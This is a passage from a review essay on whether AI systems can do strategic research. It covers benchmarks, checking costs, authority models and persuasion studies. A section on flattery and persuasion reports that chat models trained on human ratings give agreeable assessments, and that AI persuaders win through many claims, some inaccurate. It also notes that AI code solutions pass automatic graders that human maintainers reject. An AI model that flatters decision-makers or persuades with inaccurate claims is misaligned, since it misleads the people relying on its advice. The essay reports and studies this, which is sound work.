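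For 33 of the questions, the authors also wrote their own ideal answers, which other experts graded blind alongside the models' answers. Each answer was graded twice. The human answers had a solve rate of 92.4 per cent (61 passes out of 66), compared with 39.4 per cent (26 out of 66) for Fable 5, the best model, on the same questions. Fable 5's overall solve rate of 56.9 per cent is not comparable with the human figure because it covers the full set of questions.

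The gap in solve rate is very large, but the human experts had a large advantage, since each answered a question for which they had written the checklist. The scores suggest that this mattered, because most of the gap seems to come from the checklist. The human answers met 94.9 per cent of its points, and Fable 5's met 54.8 per cent. On the five general qualities, the human answers averaged 4.33 and Fable 5's averaged 4.04.

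One published question shows how this can happen. A German grocery chain with 12 billion euros in revenue wants higher margins and 20 per cent growth, and is considering three ways to expand, two of them mainly in Italy. The task is to write a one-page memo recommending one option. The model recommended improving the German stores and running a small Italian pilot, and explained why it rejected the other two options. The graders gave the memo 2 and 1.5 points out of 8 on the checklist, which also called for a breakdown of capital spending, a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy, and a discussion of the political risk from job cuts. A supervisory board may well want all of that, but a writer who has not seen the checklist has to guess which items to fit on one page.

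The selection of questions also worked against the models. A question entered the set only if a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed at least 40 per cent of the question's checklist on average. Authors rewrote the question, the checklist or both until this happened, which took about 30 attempts per question. This filter keeps questions that are hard for models, whether because they need judgement or because the checklist contains something unusual.

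The preference rankings are stronger evidence of a gap. Graders ranked the human answer above all six models' answers 74 per cent of the time. They also filled in the checklists, which may have influenced their rankings, but a preference this strong suggests that other experts saw real advantages in the human answers. A fairer test would have a second expert answer each question without seeing the checklist. If that person also solved 90 per cent, the gap between experts and models would be very hard to dispute.

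At most, EuroExec measures whether advice meets a professional standard, because nobody followed the advice to see how it worked out. It comes closer to strategic research than the other tests in one respect, because the answer has to weigh conflicting goals and constraints and then commit to a recommendation. The graders found reasoning to be the models' weakest quality.

### Writing whole research papers

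While EuroExec gives the models the question, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich had AI systems choose their own. The systems found a policy to study, worked out how to isolate its effect, collected and analysed the data, and wrote the paper, all without human involvement. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) compared 912 of these papers with 41 papers by human economists published in two leading journals. In the project's tournament, where an AI judge compares two papers at a time, the human papers won 82.9 per cent of their matches against AI papers.

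Li tested whether the AI papers lost because of their ideas or their execution. One language model summarised each paper's abstract and introduction in a paragraph covering the problem, question, method and claimed contribution. From these summaries, two other models trained on past publication decisions estimated the probability that each idea was "exceptional", meaning good enough for the top economics journals. The average was 47.1 per cent for the human papers and 16.5 per cent for the AI papers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then graded six aspects of execution from the full papers. The human papers averaged 4.38 out of 5, and the AI papers 3.84.

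These scores use different scales, so Li converted each gap into Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The result was 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li divides 2.23 by the sum of the two and concludes that ideas account for about 71 per cent of the overall gap.

The 71 per cent figure is less meaningful than it looks. Cohen's d depends on how widely the measuring instrument's scores vary, and Li acknowledges that averaging the two idea models made the effect larger than either model showed alone. A different pair of judges could have produced a different split for the same papers. The tournament results are also somewhat at odds with the conclusion, because a paper's tournament rank correlated more strongly with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22).

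Leading journals had accepted all 41 human papers. Their editors select partly for original ideas, and Li scored the papers with models trained to predict that kind of selection. The result therefore shows how far AI papers are from the best published economics. A ministry choosing between an AI system and its own policy analysts would need a comparison with the analysts' work.

Of the AI papers, 74 per cent used difference-in-differences, compared with 24 per cent of the human papers. This method compares changes over time in places that adopted a policy with changes in places that did not. A system that depends on one method will tend to study only the questions that method can answer. The AI papers matched the human ones at checking whether results held up under different assumptions, but were furthest behind at explaining why a policy had its effect. That weakness would matter a great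 deal in strategic research, since a strategist needs to know why something worked to judge whether it will still work after others respond.

Only 7 of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both idea and execution. The two scores are nearly independent, so about a quarter of the human papers would be expected to do so. However, 64 per cent of the AI papers beat the lowest human score on both measures.

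Li cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which people judged language models' research ideas to be more novel than experts' ideas but less feasible. Li treats this as consistent with the economics results, but the two conflict on novelty. This may be because an idea can look new in a short description and turn out to be unimportant or unworkable once someone tries to build a paper on it.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies on whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. The original authors, who knew the questions well, judged the AI results and rejected both. Two cases are far too few for a success rate, and people who have worked on a question may prefer their own approach. Still, the rejections fit Li's results, in which AI systems completed every step of a research project but usually fell short of published human papers, possibly because judgement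 is harder to train than execution.

### Helping human researchers

Many organisations would use AI to help their staff rather than replace them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, built a tool that reads large numbers of Reddit posts, extracts relevant quotes and sorts them into themes. They asked 11 experienced policy researchers to study two topics, climate change and children's use of social media, for 10 to 15 minutes each. The researchers used the tool for one topic and their usual methods, without AI, for the other.

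With the tool, the researchers found about two more themes on average. Seven of the 11 rated its speed positively and eight liked how easy it made the analysis, but they gave data quality the fewest positive ratings. They wanted to know who had written the posts, and two pointed out that Reddit users may be younger and spend more time online than the general public. The test counted themes without assessing their importance, and 15 minutes is too short to show whether finding more themes early leads to a better study.

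In a second test, Liu and colleagues compared the tool's output with human-written reports. They chose six reports on how Americans see AI and the economy, from organisations such as Gallup and the Pew Research Center, and extracted 22 themes by hand. They ran a larger version of the workflow on about 5.5 million Reddit entries, and separately on 1,058 interviews that a chatbot had conducted. Each source yielded 16 of the 22 themes. Those missing from the interviews included mental health at work and the fairness of AI hiring tools, which the interview script did not cover. The Reddit posts added some concrete proposals that were not in the reports, including a universal basic income.

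Recovering 16 of 22 themes is a good result for a first look at a topic, but someone who relied on either source alone would have missed more than a quarter of what the reports covered, with no sign of the gap in the output. The participants saw the tool as a way to start a project. Liu and colleagues note that people on informal forums rarely propose specific policies.

More themes may not lead to better decisions either, just as the broader picture in the experiment by Kanis and colleagues did not improve foresight. According to a summary from the Academy of Management, the managers, who were working under time pressure, also felt more overloaded with information and felt less ownership.

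### Weaknesses that the tests share

The use of AI judges is the most serious weakness in the evidence on research papers. Li used them to grade both ideas and execution, and the Zurich project used one to judge its tournament. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, graded execution for Li and judged the Zurich tournament, so any agreement between the two sets of results is weak confirmation.

Arnal and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, grade the EuroExec answers. Its rankings agreed with those of individual human graders more closely than the human graders agreed with each other. But it exaggerated the differences between models, giving Fable 5 an average of 4.54 where people gave 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72 where people gave 3.04. An AI judge like this may be good enough to rank models, but its scores are a poor guide to whether the best one is good enough to use.

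Averaging many AI judgements makes them more stable. In *Generative AI Evaluation Strategic Decisions*, Doshi and colleagues had AI models rank two sets of 60 business models and found that single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased. Combining evaluations across different AI models, prompts and assigned roles produced rankings that resembled those of human experts. But experts can be wrong too. The three investors in the Kickstarter test scored from 0.04 to 0.45 with the same information, so a model that imitated one of them perfectly might have learned almost nothing about which ventures succeed.

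Human judges can also favor work that is less accurate. Allen and McDonald describe an older experiment with 758 staff at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On one complex business case, the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, yet judges gave their write-ups higher marks for quality. The EuroExec graders also disagreed considerably with each other. The correlation between two graders' scores for the same answer was only 0.29 for quality and 0.52 for the checklist. The study can rank models by averaging over hundreds of questions, but a client who asks one expert to review one AI report will get a much less reliable verdict.

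A second weakness is that most of these tests need an answer that someone can score. The battery simulation has fixed rules, EuroExec has its checklists, and Liu and colleagues had a list of themes from existing reports. The Kickstarter outcomes were unknown at first, but the researchers could get them within weeks. Much strategic research concerns questions for which no such answer will be available before the decision. A system's success on scorable questions may not carry over to these. The different results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show that a system can succeed on one scorable test and do much worse on another.

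The most important samples are also small. With 30 Kickstarter projects, a rank correlation below about 0.31 could easily arise by chance, so the test can separate the best models from the crowd of managers but cannot show which of the top few models is best. The human data are even more limited, with three investors, 33 expert answers and 41 published papers. Adding more AI runs costs little but does not enlarge these samples.

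Finally, developers have replaced most of the models in these tests. The Kickstarter and battery studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and even EuroExec's models are no longer the newest. Newer models are usually better, so it is reasonable to guess that the AI scores for prediction and written advice are lower bounds. That guess is less safe for the battery simulation, where the newer models did worse. The simulation's code is public through the *BBB Benchmark* page, so researchers who have access to the simulation can test whether the decline has continued.

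The table gives the main results, using the same questions or projects for people and AI wherever the study allows it.

| Task | Human result | AI result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 30 Kickstarter projects by money raised (Csaszar and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.45 for the best of three investors, 0.19 for the crowd of managers | 0.74 for the best model | Money actually raised |
| Pick the five most successful of those projects | 85% of the possible value for the crowd, about 50% for the best investor | Over 83% for the stronger models | Money actually raised |
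| Run a simulated battery company for eight years (Allen and McDonald) | Average of 249 MBA students, used as the reference | Above it for o3-mini and three other models from around early 2025, below it for GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | The simulation's results, combined by the researchers |
| Answer 33 executive questions (Arnal and colleagues) | 92.4% solved, by the authors of the questions | 39.4% solved by the best model | Two human experts per answer, blind |
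| Write an economics paper on a policy (Li) | 41 journal papers, which won 82.9% of matches against AI papers | 7 of 912 papers beat the human median on both idea and execution | AI models |
| Find the themes in six reports on AI and the economy (Liu and colleagues) | 22 themes, extracted by hand | 16 of the 22 from Reddit, and 16 from interviews | The researchers themselves |

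## Whether good strategic judgement can be trained and checked

A common argument holds that AI will master strategic research late, well after coding and mathematics. It depends on verifiability, which means how cheaply and reliably someone can tell whether a piece of work is right. The argument has three premises:

1. AI improves fastest at tasks where checking an answer is cheap.
2. Checking an answer to a strategic question is expensive, and often impossible before the decision.
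3. Skill at coding and mathematics does not carry over to strategy well enough to make up for this.

There is good evidence that AI improves faster at tasks whose results are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. A program that can run code or verify a proof can grade millions of attempts without human help. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, credit this kind of training with recent leaps in mathematics, code and protein structure prediction.

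Strategic work has no such grader. A researcher who recommends a site for an air base may wait ten years for the result, and will never see how another site would have done. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate among scholars, Mari Sako applies the economist Daron Acemoglu's term "hard-to-learn" to such tasks, because no simple rule links the action to the outcome. Felipe Csaszar argues in the same debate that AI can do strategy. He agrees that the lack of a feedback signal is the main bottleneck, but thinks researchers can build one.

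### Checking strategic work in parts

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen replies that the contrast with coding is overstated. Nobody has a perfect test for whether code is simple, well documented or easy to maintain, yet AI systems have improved at all of these. This is a fair point, but a finding cited in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) weakens it. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known set of software problems. Models do improve at skills that have no perfect test, but their scores exaggerate the improvement.

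Gooen also proposes several ways to test strategic skill. Each checks part of the work, but none can show that a particular recommendation is right.

| Test | What a good result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | The system predicts events accurately | Whether it can come up with good options |
| Strategy games such as Civilization 5 | It can plan over many turns against opponents who respond | Whether the skill survives without fixed rules |
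| Internal consistency | Its claims do not contradict each other | Whether a consistent view is true |
| Predicting what particular experts would conclude after long deliberation | It can reproduce careful human judgement cheaply | Whether the experts are right |

Consistency checks take little effort and can be run immediately. Suppose a system tells the mid-sized country in the earlier example that it has a 12 per cent chance of losing its foreign model for 90 days in a row, and a 10 per cent chance of losing it for 30. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because every 90-day loss includes a 30-day loss. Gooen adds similar light checks, such as comparing the answers of smaller and larger models and asking for more justification for surprising claims.

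Predicting experts' considered views is more ambitious. The system records its prediction of what an expert will conclude, the expert then spends perhaps two weeks on the question, and the developer compares the two. Each comparison can also serve as a training example. But experts often disagree. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 48 studies of peer review that found average agreement between reviewers of 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that predicts one expert well may therefore have learned that person's habits rather than good judgement.

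Csaszar wants strategy scholars to build standard tests, such as predicting how share prices will react to a company's strategic announcement. These would give models plenty of practice, although a share price on the day reflects what investors think of the strategy, not whether it works. Karim Lakhani, another participant in the debate, proposes tournaments in which people, people with AI, and eventually AI agents alone tackle the same strategic challenge. He takes the idea from Robert Axelrod's contests between computer programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. A tournament would at least include opponents who respond, which most existing tests lack.

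### Learning judgement from past decisions

Even where nobody can check an answer directly, there may be a long record of how people judged similar work. Gong and colleagues used such a record to train models in what they call scientific taste, the ability to tell which untested research ideas deserve attention. They could not know which ideas were good, so they used the prestige of the journal that published each one as a proxy.

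They turned each article into a short pitch that gave the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. They then fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further on new examples) to sort the pitches into four tiers. Each of eight social sciences had its own training set of roughly 2,000 to 5,600 pitches. The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025.

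Random guessing would get 25 per cent right. The best fine-tuned model in each field scored between 55.0 per cent, in public administration, and 85.5 per cent, in psychology. In management, the researchers also gave the test to people and to 11 frontier models:

- The best fine-tuned model scored 59.2 per cent.
- The majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6 per cent, leaving out ties.
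- The frontier models scored 31.1 per cent on average.

The winning model in management has 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and training it takes about an hour on one graphics processor. The fine-tuned models tended to be more confident when they were right, so a funder could let the model sort the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people.

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds. Only about three experts rated each pitch on average, so a majority often meant two people. The experts also had to guess a journal's tier without seeing the methods, which editors normally weigh heavily. They had not studied thousands of labelled pitches either.

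Still, the study is a serious problem for the usual version of the argument. The models learned a kind of judgement that has no easy check, and they learned it from past decisions that people had made for other purposes. So even if the second premise is true, it doesn't follow that training is impossible.

But a model trained this way learns to favour whatever was rewarded in its training records. Gong and colleagues say clearly that journal tier is a proxy for quality. A ministry that trained a model on thirty years of accepted and rejected proposals would get a good predictor of what ministers accept. To learn which proposals worked, the model would also need the results of thousands of comparable proposals. Investment firms and large grant-makers may have such records, but an air force choosing where to put its bombers does not.

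Records of results also cover only the options that somebody tried. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* describes a formal model of an industry in which AI agents choose business models from large catalogues and learn from the results. The agents become well calibrated about the path they follow, and the market settles into what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Nothing that happens contradicts anyone's beliefs, so beliefs about untried options can stay wrong indefinitely.

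### Whether skill in coding carries over

None of this would matter much if models could learn general reasoning from code and mathematics and then apply it to strategy. Reed argues against this in an essay disputing the idea that AI companies can automate their own research and then quickly get systems that are superhuman at everything. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

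Reed mainly argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, which requires real problems with real feedback. Coding is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, while for most other tasks it contains descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. In Reed's example, Claude can write compellingly about the card game Dominion, which has plenty of strategy advice online, but isn't great at playing it.

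Reed argues that teaching models to do more with less data does not help when the relevant data do not exist at all. Simulating the missing data fails for a related reason, since a simulated market needs buyers with preferences, and real buyers reveal theirs only when they buy. Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess.

The evidence is mixed on whether skill at reasoning carries over to strategic judgement. In Gong and colleagues' study, frontier models that were very good at reasoning did little better than chance at judging pitches, and letting GPT-5.5 reason at length did not make it more accurate. In management, reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning did worse than simply training on the outcomes. The battery simulation described earlier, in which newer models did worse than some older ones, also fits Reed's view. However, models with higher scores on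 hard academic questions tended to predict better in the Kickstarter tournament, which does not fit his view.

Training therefore seems to carry over to some extent, at least to comparing options that someone has already described. It seems to carry over much less to unwritten professional standards and to commitments whose results take years to appear. Much of a strategic study also consists of reading, calculation and code, and the verifiability argument is no reason to expect AI systems to learn those parts late.

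Reed thinks the gap is temporary, because companies can get the missing data by deploying their models widely and persuading customers to share what happened. On this view, AI will get better at strategic research partly because organisations use it for that purpose, and those with good records of their own decisions will have valuable data to sell.

### The need for original theories

Teppo Felin argues more radically in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI can't do strategy at all. He holds the theory-based view of strategy, in which a good strategy starts from an original theory of cause and effect that competitors do not share. AI instead learns from past text and returns what most of it supports. He imagines a language model trained on all the scientific writing available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. Asked about Galileo, the model would return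 the prevailing view that he was wrong.

*Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper from the same special issue, explains why this might happen. A language model learns frequent patterns more strongly than rare ones. When it writes, it gives most of the probability to a few common continuations, and the software usually picks from those. The paper cites tests from 2023 in which models could decode a message whose letters had been shifted by 13 places, a common code online, but failed when the shift was 2 or 8. The rule is the same for every shift, so the models must have relied on having seen the common version.

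The paper's main business example is the iPhone. In 2007 most of the industry believed that phones needed physical keys or a stylus, removable batteries, lightweight operating systems and plastic screens. Apple rejected all of these beliefs at once. Almost nothing in the industry's writing would have led a model trained on it to propose that combination.

Felin also cites two studies of investment. Bonelli found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning tools backed more companies that resembled past successes and fewer of the unusual ones that became very large successes. Gius found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a startup's success. If Gius is right, averaging many AI judgements could remove the most useful information in them.

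The replies in the special issue mostly question whether people are any different:

- Csaszar points out that humans also learn only from the past. He thinks AI can reach new ideas by searching huge numbers of combinations, by having agents challenge each other's assumptions, and by combining language models with other kinds of model.
- Lakhani argues that most strategy recombines existing knowledge. Even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier work on flight. He adds that the fair comparison is with fallible experts, and cites a study in which experienced dentists missed about 49 per cent of cavities.
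- Jessica Hullman takes a middle position. For routine decisions such as marketing campaigns, developers can train models on past results. For major decisions that depend on innovation, she says it isn't clear what the correct answers in the training data would look like.

Hullman's point seems the most important. The claim that models return the average of what people have written describes models that have learned only to imitate text. Reinforcement learning rewards what works, even when it is rare, and has brought large gains in mathematics. *Mean Articulation Machines* treats unfamiliar mathematics as a weak area, but its benchmark results end in 2025. Hullman warns that reinforcement learning still keeps a model fairly close to its original training, and it needs a reward. So the theory-based objection largely depends on whether strategic judgement can be verified.

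The examples are also weaker than they look. Most scholars in 1633 would have given the same answer as Felin's imaginary model. The iPhone is a single contrarian bet, chosen as an example after it had succeeded. A useful strategist has to tell such bets apart from the many that fail, and *Mean Articulation Machines* acknowledges that no benchmark measures this ability in people or machines.

The objection also matters less outside business. A company gains an advantage by seeing what its rivals miss, but a government that stores spare chips for its hospitals is safer even if every neighbour does the same. For much public strategy, a competent version of a known idea is enough. The cases that need a new idea can be very important, as in RAND's bomber study.

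### When an AI strategist needs authority

Even an AI system with excellent judgement is useful only if people act on its advice, and they have reason to hesitate when they can't check it. Gans (2025) models this problem mathematically in *AI as Strategist*. The model is a thought experiment, and Gans assumes without testing that AI is stronger where data are plentiful and people are stronger where a decision calls for intuition.

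In the model, an organisation faces several linked decisions. Each has one choice that is right when considered alone, and each pair of decisions earns extra revenue if the choices fit together. The manager in charge of a decision is right with probability ν<sub>P</sub>, and the strategist, human or AI, is right with probability ν<sub>S</sub>. A strategist with formal authority simply imposes a choice. Without authority, the strategist can only recommend one. The manager follows the recommendation with probability ρ and otherwise acts on their own view, so the chance of a right choice is:

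ρν<sub>S</sub> + (1 − ρ)ν<sub>P</sub>

With authority the chance is ν<sub>S</sub>, so authority adds (1 − ρ)(ν<sub>S</sub> − ν<sub>P</sub>). In one of Gans's examples, a bank is deciding how to manage risk. The AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the manager is right 70 per cent of the time, and the manager follows advice 60 per cent of the time. Advice raises the chance of a right choice from 70 to 82 per cent, and authority would raise it to 90. If the manager followed 95 per cent of the advice, advice alone would reach 89 per cent and authority would add almost nothing. (Gans gives a larger benefit from authority in this example, because a later formula values advice that the manager follows at the manager's accuracy instead of the strategist's.)

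Authority can also help by making decisions fit together. In another example, a retail manager chooses the store format that is best in isolation, but the chain would earn more from one that suited its chosen market. A strategist who knows less about store formats can still add value by insisting that the format suit the market.

The model implies that an AI needs the least authority where it is strongest. When data is plentiful, the AI can show its evidence and track record, so managers will tend to follow its advice anyway. In another version of the paper, Gans concludes that a transparent AI can guide people through influence, while an opaque one needs formal control before its expertise has much effect. But an organisation has little reason to give control to an AI whose advice it can't assess.

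The formula does not require people to follow good advice more often than bad advice. If the AI is right only half the time but the manager follows it 90 per cent of the time, the manager's accuracy falls from 70 to 52 per cent. Trust is valuable only if people agree with the AI for good reasons, and they may agree with it for at least two bad reasons.

### Flattery and persuasion

An AI may win agreement by telling people what they already think. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings of their answers, and Gong and colleagues cite evidence that this makes the models' assessments agreeable and lenient. A minister who mentions a favourite option may therefore get a study that supports it. The minister will always follow that advice and will be right no more often than before, but will probably feel more certain.

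James Evans, another participant in the *Strategy Science* debate, describes experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without much thought. People who received a single credible recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true new information from false. They did much better, though they felt less sure, when the AI was openly biased for or against their initial view. When AIs with opposing biases argued in front of them, people were more accurate and better calibrated. An organisation could imitate this by asking for two opposed briefs instead of one recommendation.

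An AI may also win agreement because it is very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did.

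After coaching on the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation without this restriction and about 12 with it. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Participants barely noticed inaccuracy. The correlation between the share of false claims and participants' feeling that their partner had made things up was 0.05.

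The participants were volunteers in paid online studies, and a senior official reading a brief may be harder to persuade. But knowledge of the issue gave only modest protection. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about it and 5.4 among those who knew more. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a minister may sign a decision within days of reading the brief.

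A convincing brief is therefore only weakly more likely to be correct. Suppose a reader thinks a recommendation has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and that the AI could persuade them 90 per cent of the time if it were right and 80 per cent of the time if it were wrong. Being persuaded should then raise their confidence only to about 53 per cent. The Boston Consulting Group experiment described earlier supports this, since judges preferred the write-ups of consultants who were more often wrong.

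Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that limiting the length of the brief and the number of claims it relies on would be one inexpensive precaution. A reader can't check 37 claims before a meeting but might manage five. A short brief can still be wrong, so someone has to open the sources behind those five claims, and the cost of the research includes their time.

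## What a usable piece of research costs from an AI and from a person

Published prices for AI research usually leave out the time people spend checking it. They also fail to distinguish three costs. The cost per run is the bill for one attempt, even if it produces nothing. The cost per finished paper is the total bill divided by the number of complete documents. The cost per usable result is the total bill, including checking, divided by the number of documents someone can rely on. A ministry or foundation that wants advice should compare the cost per usable result with what a person would charge for one.

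*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes an independent test of The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that generates ideas for machine learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about them. Of 12 ideas, 5 failed and 7 became manuscripts. The computing cost $42 in total, or $3.50 per idea and $6 per manuscript. The manuscripts also took about 25 hours of human work, roughly 3.5 hours each, mostly by an undergraduate. At any wage above about $1.70 an hour, this work cost more than the computing.

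The testers considered the papers relatively low in quality, so the cost of a usable one depends on the buyer's standard. If none of the seven met it, the buyer would have spent $42 and 25 hours without getting a usable paper.

### The cost formula

The checking cost is the human time, priced at a wage, needed to decide whether an AI result can be used. Once it is included, the cost per usable result is:

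(run cost + checking hours × wage) ÷ share of results that are usable

In an illustrative case, an AI run costs $20, someone spends 6 hours checking the result at $100 an hour, and 40 per cent of results are usable. Each usable result then costs $620 ÷ 0.4, or $1,550. A person who takes 60 hours at the same wage, and whose work is usable 80 per cent of the time, costs $6,000 ÷ 0.8, or $7,500 per usable result. The AI costs about a fifth as much, and it stays cheaper until its usable share falls below about 8 per cent ($620 ÷ $7,500).

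The table changes one figure at a time. The person's price stays at $7,500 throughout.

| Change to the example (all figures illustrative) | Cost per usable AI result |
|---|---|
| No change | $1,550 |
| The run is free | $1,500 |
| The run costs $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Checking takes 3 hours | $800 |
| Checking takes 30 hours | $7,550 |
| Only 8% of results are usable | $7,750 |

Computing is a small part of the cost in this example. A free model would save $50, while halving the checking time would save $750. Thirty hours of checking seems reasonable given that in the RAND project on AGI forecasts, each of the four coauthors independently checked every reference, which would have taken 32 hours in total if each needed one working day. Human work also needs review, and six hours of checking would raise the person's price from $7,500 to $8,250.

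METR (2026) describes two published measures similar to this formula. The "cost-of-pass" of Erol and colleagues (2025) is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, and the buyer then chooses whichever model or human expert is cheapest for each problem. GDPval, a 2025 test of AI on professional tasks, also counts the time and cost of expert review and human rework.

Cost-of-pass and the formula both assume that retries are independent. If 40 per cent of attempts are usable, a buyer would then need 2.5 on average. But a model that fails on a question because it lacks the necessary knowledge or judgement will probably fail again. A cautious buyer might try the AI once and hire a person if the result is unusable. That costs an average of $620 plus 60 per cent of $7,500, or $5,120. The saving over hiring a person from the start is about a third, compared with four fifths if retries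 are independent.

The formula also assumes that checking identifies the usable results, which is harder to defend for strategic research. Suppose reviewers spend 6 hours on each result, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and accept 90 per cent of usable results and 20 per cent of unusable ones. Out of 100 AI results, which cost $62,000 in total, they accept 36 usable ones and 12 unusable ones. Each accepted usable result therefore costs about $1,720, and the client acts on one unusable result for every three usable ones. Out of 100 human results, the reviewers accept 72 usable ones and 4 unusable ones. Each accepted usable result costs about $9,170, and the client acts on one unusable result for every 18 usable ones.

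With these figures, the AI remains cheaper only if acting on a bad result costs less than about $27,000. A flawed market summary may well cost less than that, but a government that spends 90 million on the wrong reserve system loses thousands of times more. For large strategic decisions, the reviewers' error rate therefore matters far more than the price of the research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, mentions several studies that treat the cost of a mistake as part of the decision, but few of the published prices include that cost.

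### What the published prices leave out

The best-known figure comes from *The AI Scientist* (2024), which put the cost at around $10 to $15 per paper. The developers divided the total cost of their runs by the number of papers generated. An automated reviewer scored the papers, so the figure includes no human checking. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (September 2026) still priced a "workshop-calibre" manuscript at under $15.

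A later version of the system did produce a paper good enough for a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference, but at a higher price. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, estimated that it cost around $140 and took up to 15 hours, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. He gave this estimate after Nature published the work, in March 2026 according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), but the AI-written paper was reviewed for a 2025 workshop.

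The $140 excludes the cost of the papers that failed. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team submitted three papers to a workshop that accepted 70 per cent of submissions, and one passed. If all three cost about the same, the successful one cost $420. The team also picked out the most promising outputs at each stage, and the $140 doesn't include the hours they spent on this. Without this filtering, according to the paper, the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a greater total cost.

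*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated system from the company Analemma ran for 417 hours in early 2026 and wrote 166 papers on AI for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. The cost includes the processors for the experiments as well as the model's text. Volunteers then wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, and 16 papers reached the average score that would count as acceptable at a leading conference. If the reviewed papers cost the same as the rest, the company spent $9,800 on reviewed papers for each one that reached that score.

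Even that figure may be too low, because 14 of the 16 papers had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviews, only 2 averaged the acceptance score, or one per $53,200 spent. This standard is strict because no reviewer gave any paper more than the acceptance score, so one lower score was enough to pull the average below it. The reviewers' unpaid time would add about $85,000, almost half of the original bill, at an illustrative three hours per review and $100 an hour.

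Prices for smaller projects have similar gaps. *ARISE* (2025) describes a system that writes survey papers, *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) describes one that generates research ideas, and *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes one that revises existing papers.

| Work and date | Published price | What the price leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *ARISE*, November 2025 | $10 to $20 per survey paper | Human review, which the developers lacked the time and resources to arrange |
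| *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, November 2026 | About $0.19 per idea with GPT-5.4 | A full count of failed attempts, and the knowledge graph that all the ideas share |
| *AppliedScientist*, September 2026 | About $65 per revised paper | The cost of the original paper |

Experiments can also take longer and cost more than the writing. According to *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), testing a design under many conditions can stretch a data systems research project to weeks. A strategic study seldom needs a cluster of processors, but it may need interviews, private records or a war game, and using a cheaper model does not reduce the cost of those.

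Machines could do some of the checking. *FactReview* (2026) puts the average model cost of checking a paper's claims at $3.20, or $14.40 in total when the system also completes an experiment. Six hours of an expert's time costs far more. But automated checks help only if they agree with human judgment. In *MLReplicate* (2026), automated reviewers accepted 10 of 37 papers from six research systems, and human experts who then read those 10 were markedly more critical. A buyer who relied on the automated verdicts would have overestimated how many papers were usable and so underestimated the price of each usable one.

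The published example closest to strategic research is *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026), a political history of twelve countries. Four models scored the power of the state and of civil society in each country for each decade, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each model listed a decade's main events before scoring it. The whole project took about 1,600 model calls, cost roughly $15 and ran in a few hours on a laptop.

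Songhori compared the results with V-Dem, an existing project that combines experts' ratings of political institutions, rather than commissioning new expert scores. The two agreed to some extent on changes in the power of society, but for changes in state power the correlation was close to zero in most countries. This does not show that the models were wrong, because V-Dem's measure of state power covers only the state's authority over its territory and barely changes in established states. Close agreement would not have shown that the models were right either, because V-Dem's ratings were probably in their training data.

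Anyone relying on the scores would therefore need historians to check them. The 1,600 calls cover about 200 decades of national history, with two calls per decade from each of four models. If a historian spent 15 minutes on each decade at $100 an hour, checking would cost $5,000, more than 300 times the price of the run. Songhori recommends using the models for a first pass and saving the experts for contested cases. If a fifth of the decades were contested, checking would cost $1,000, but the historians would miss any mistake that all four models shared.

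### The expenditure horizon

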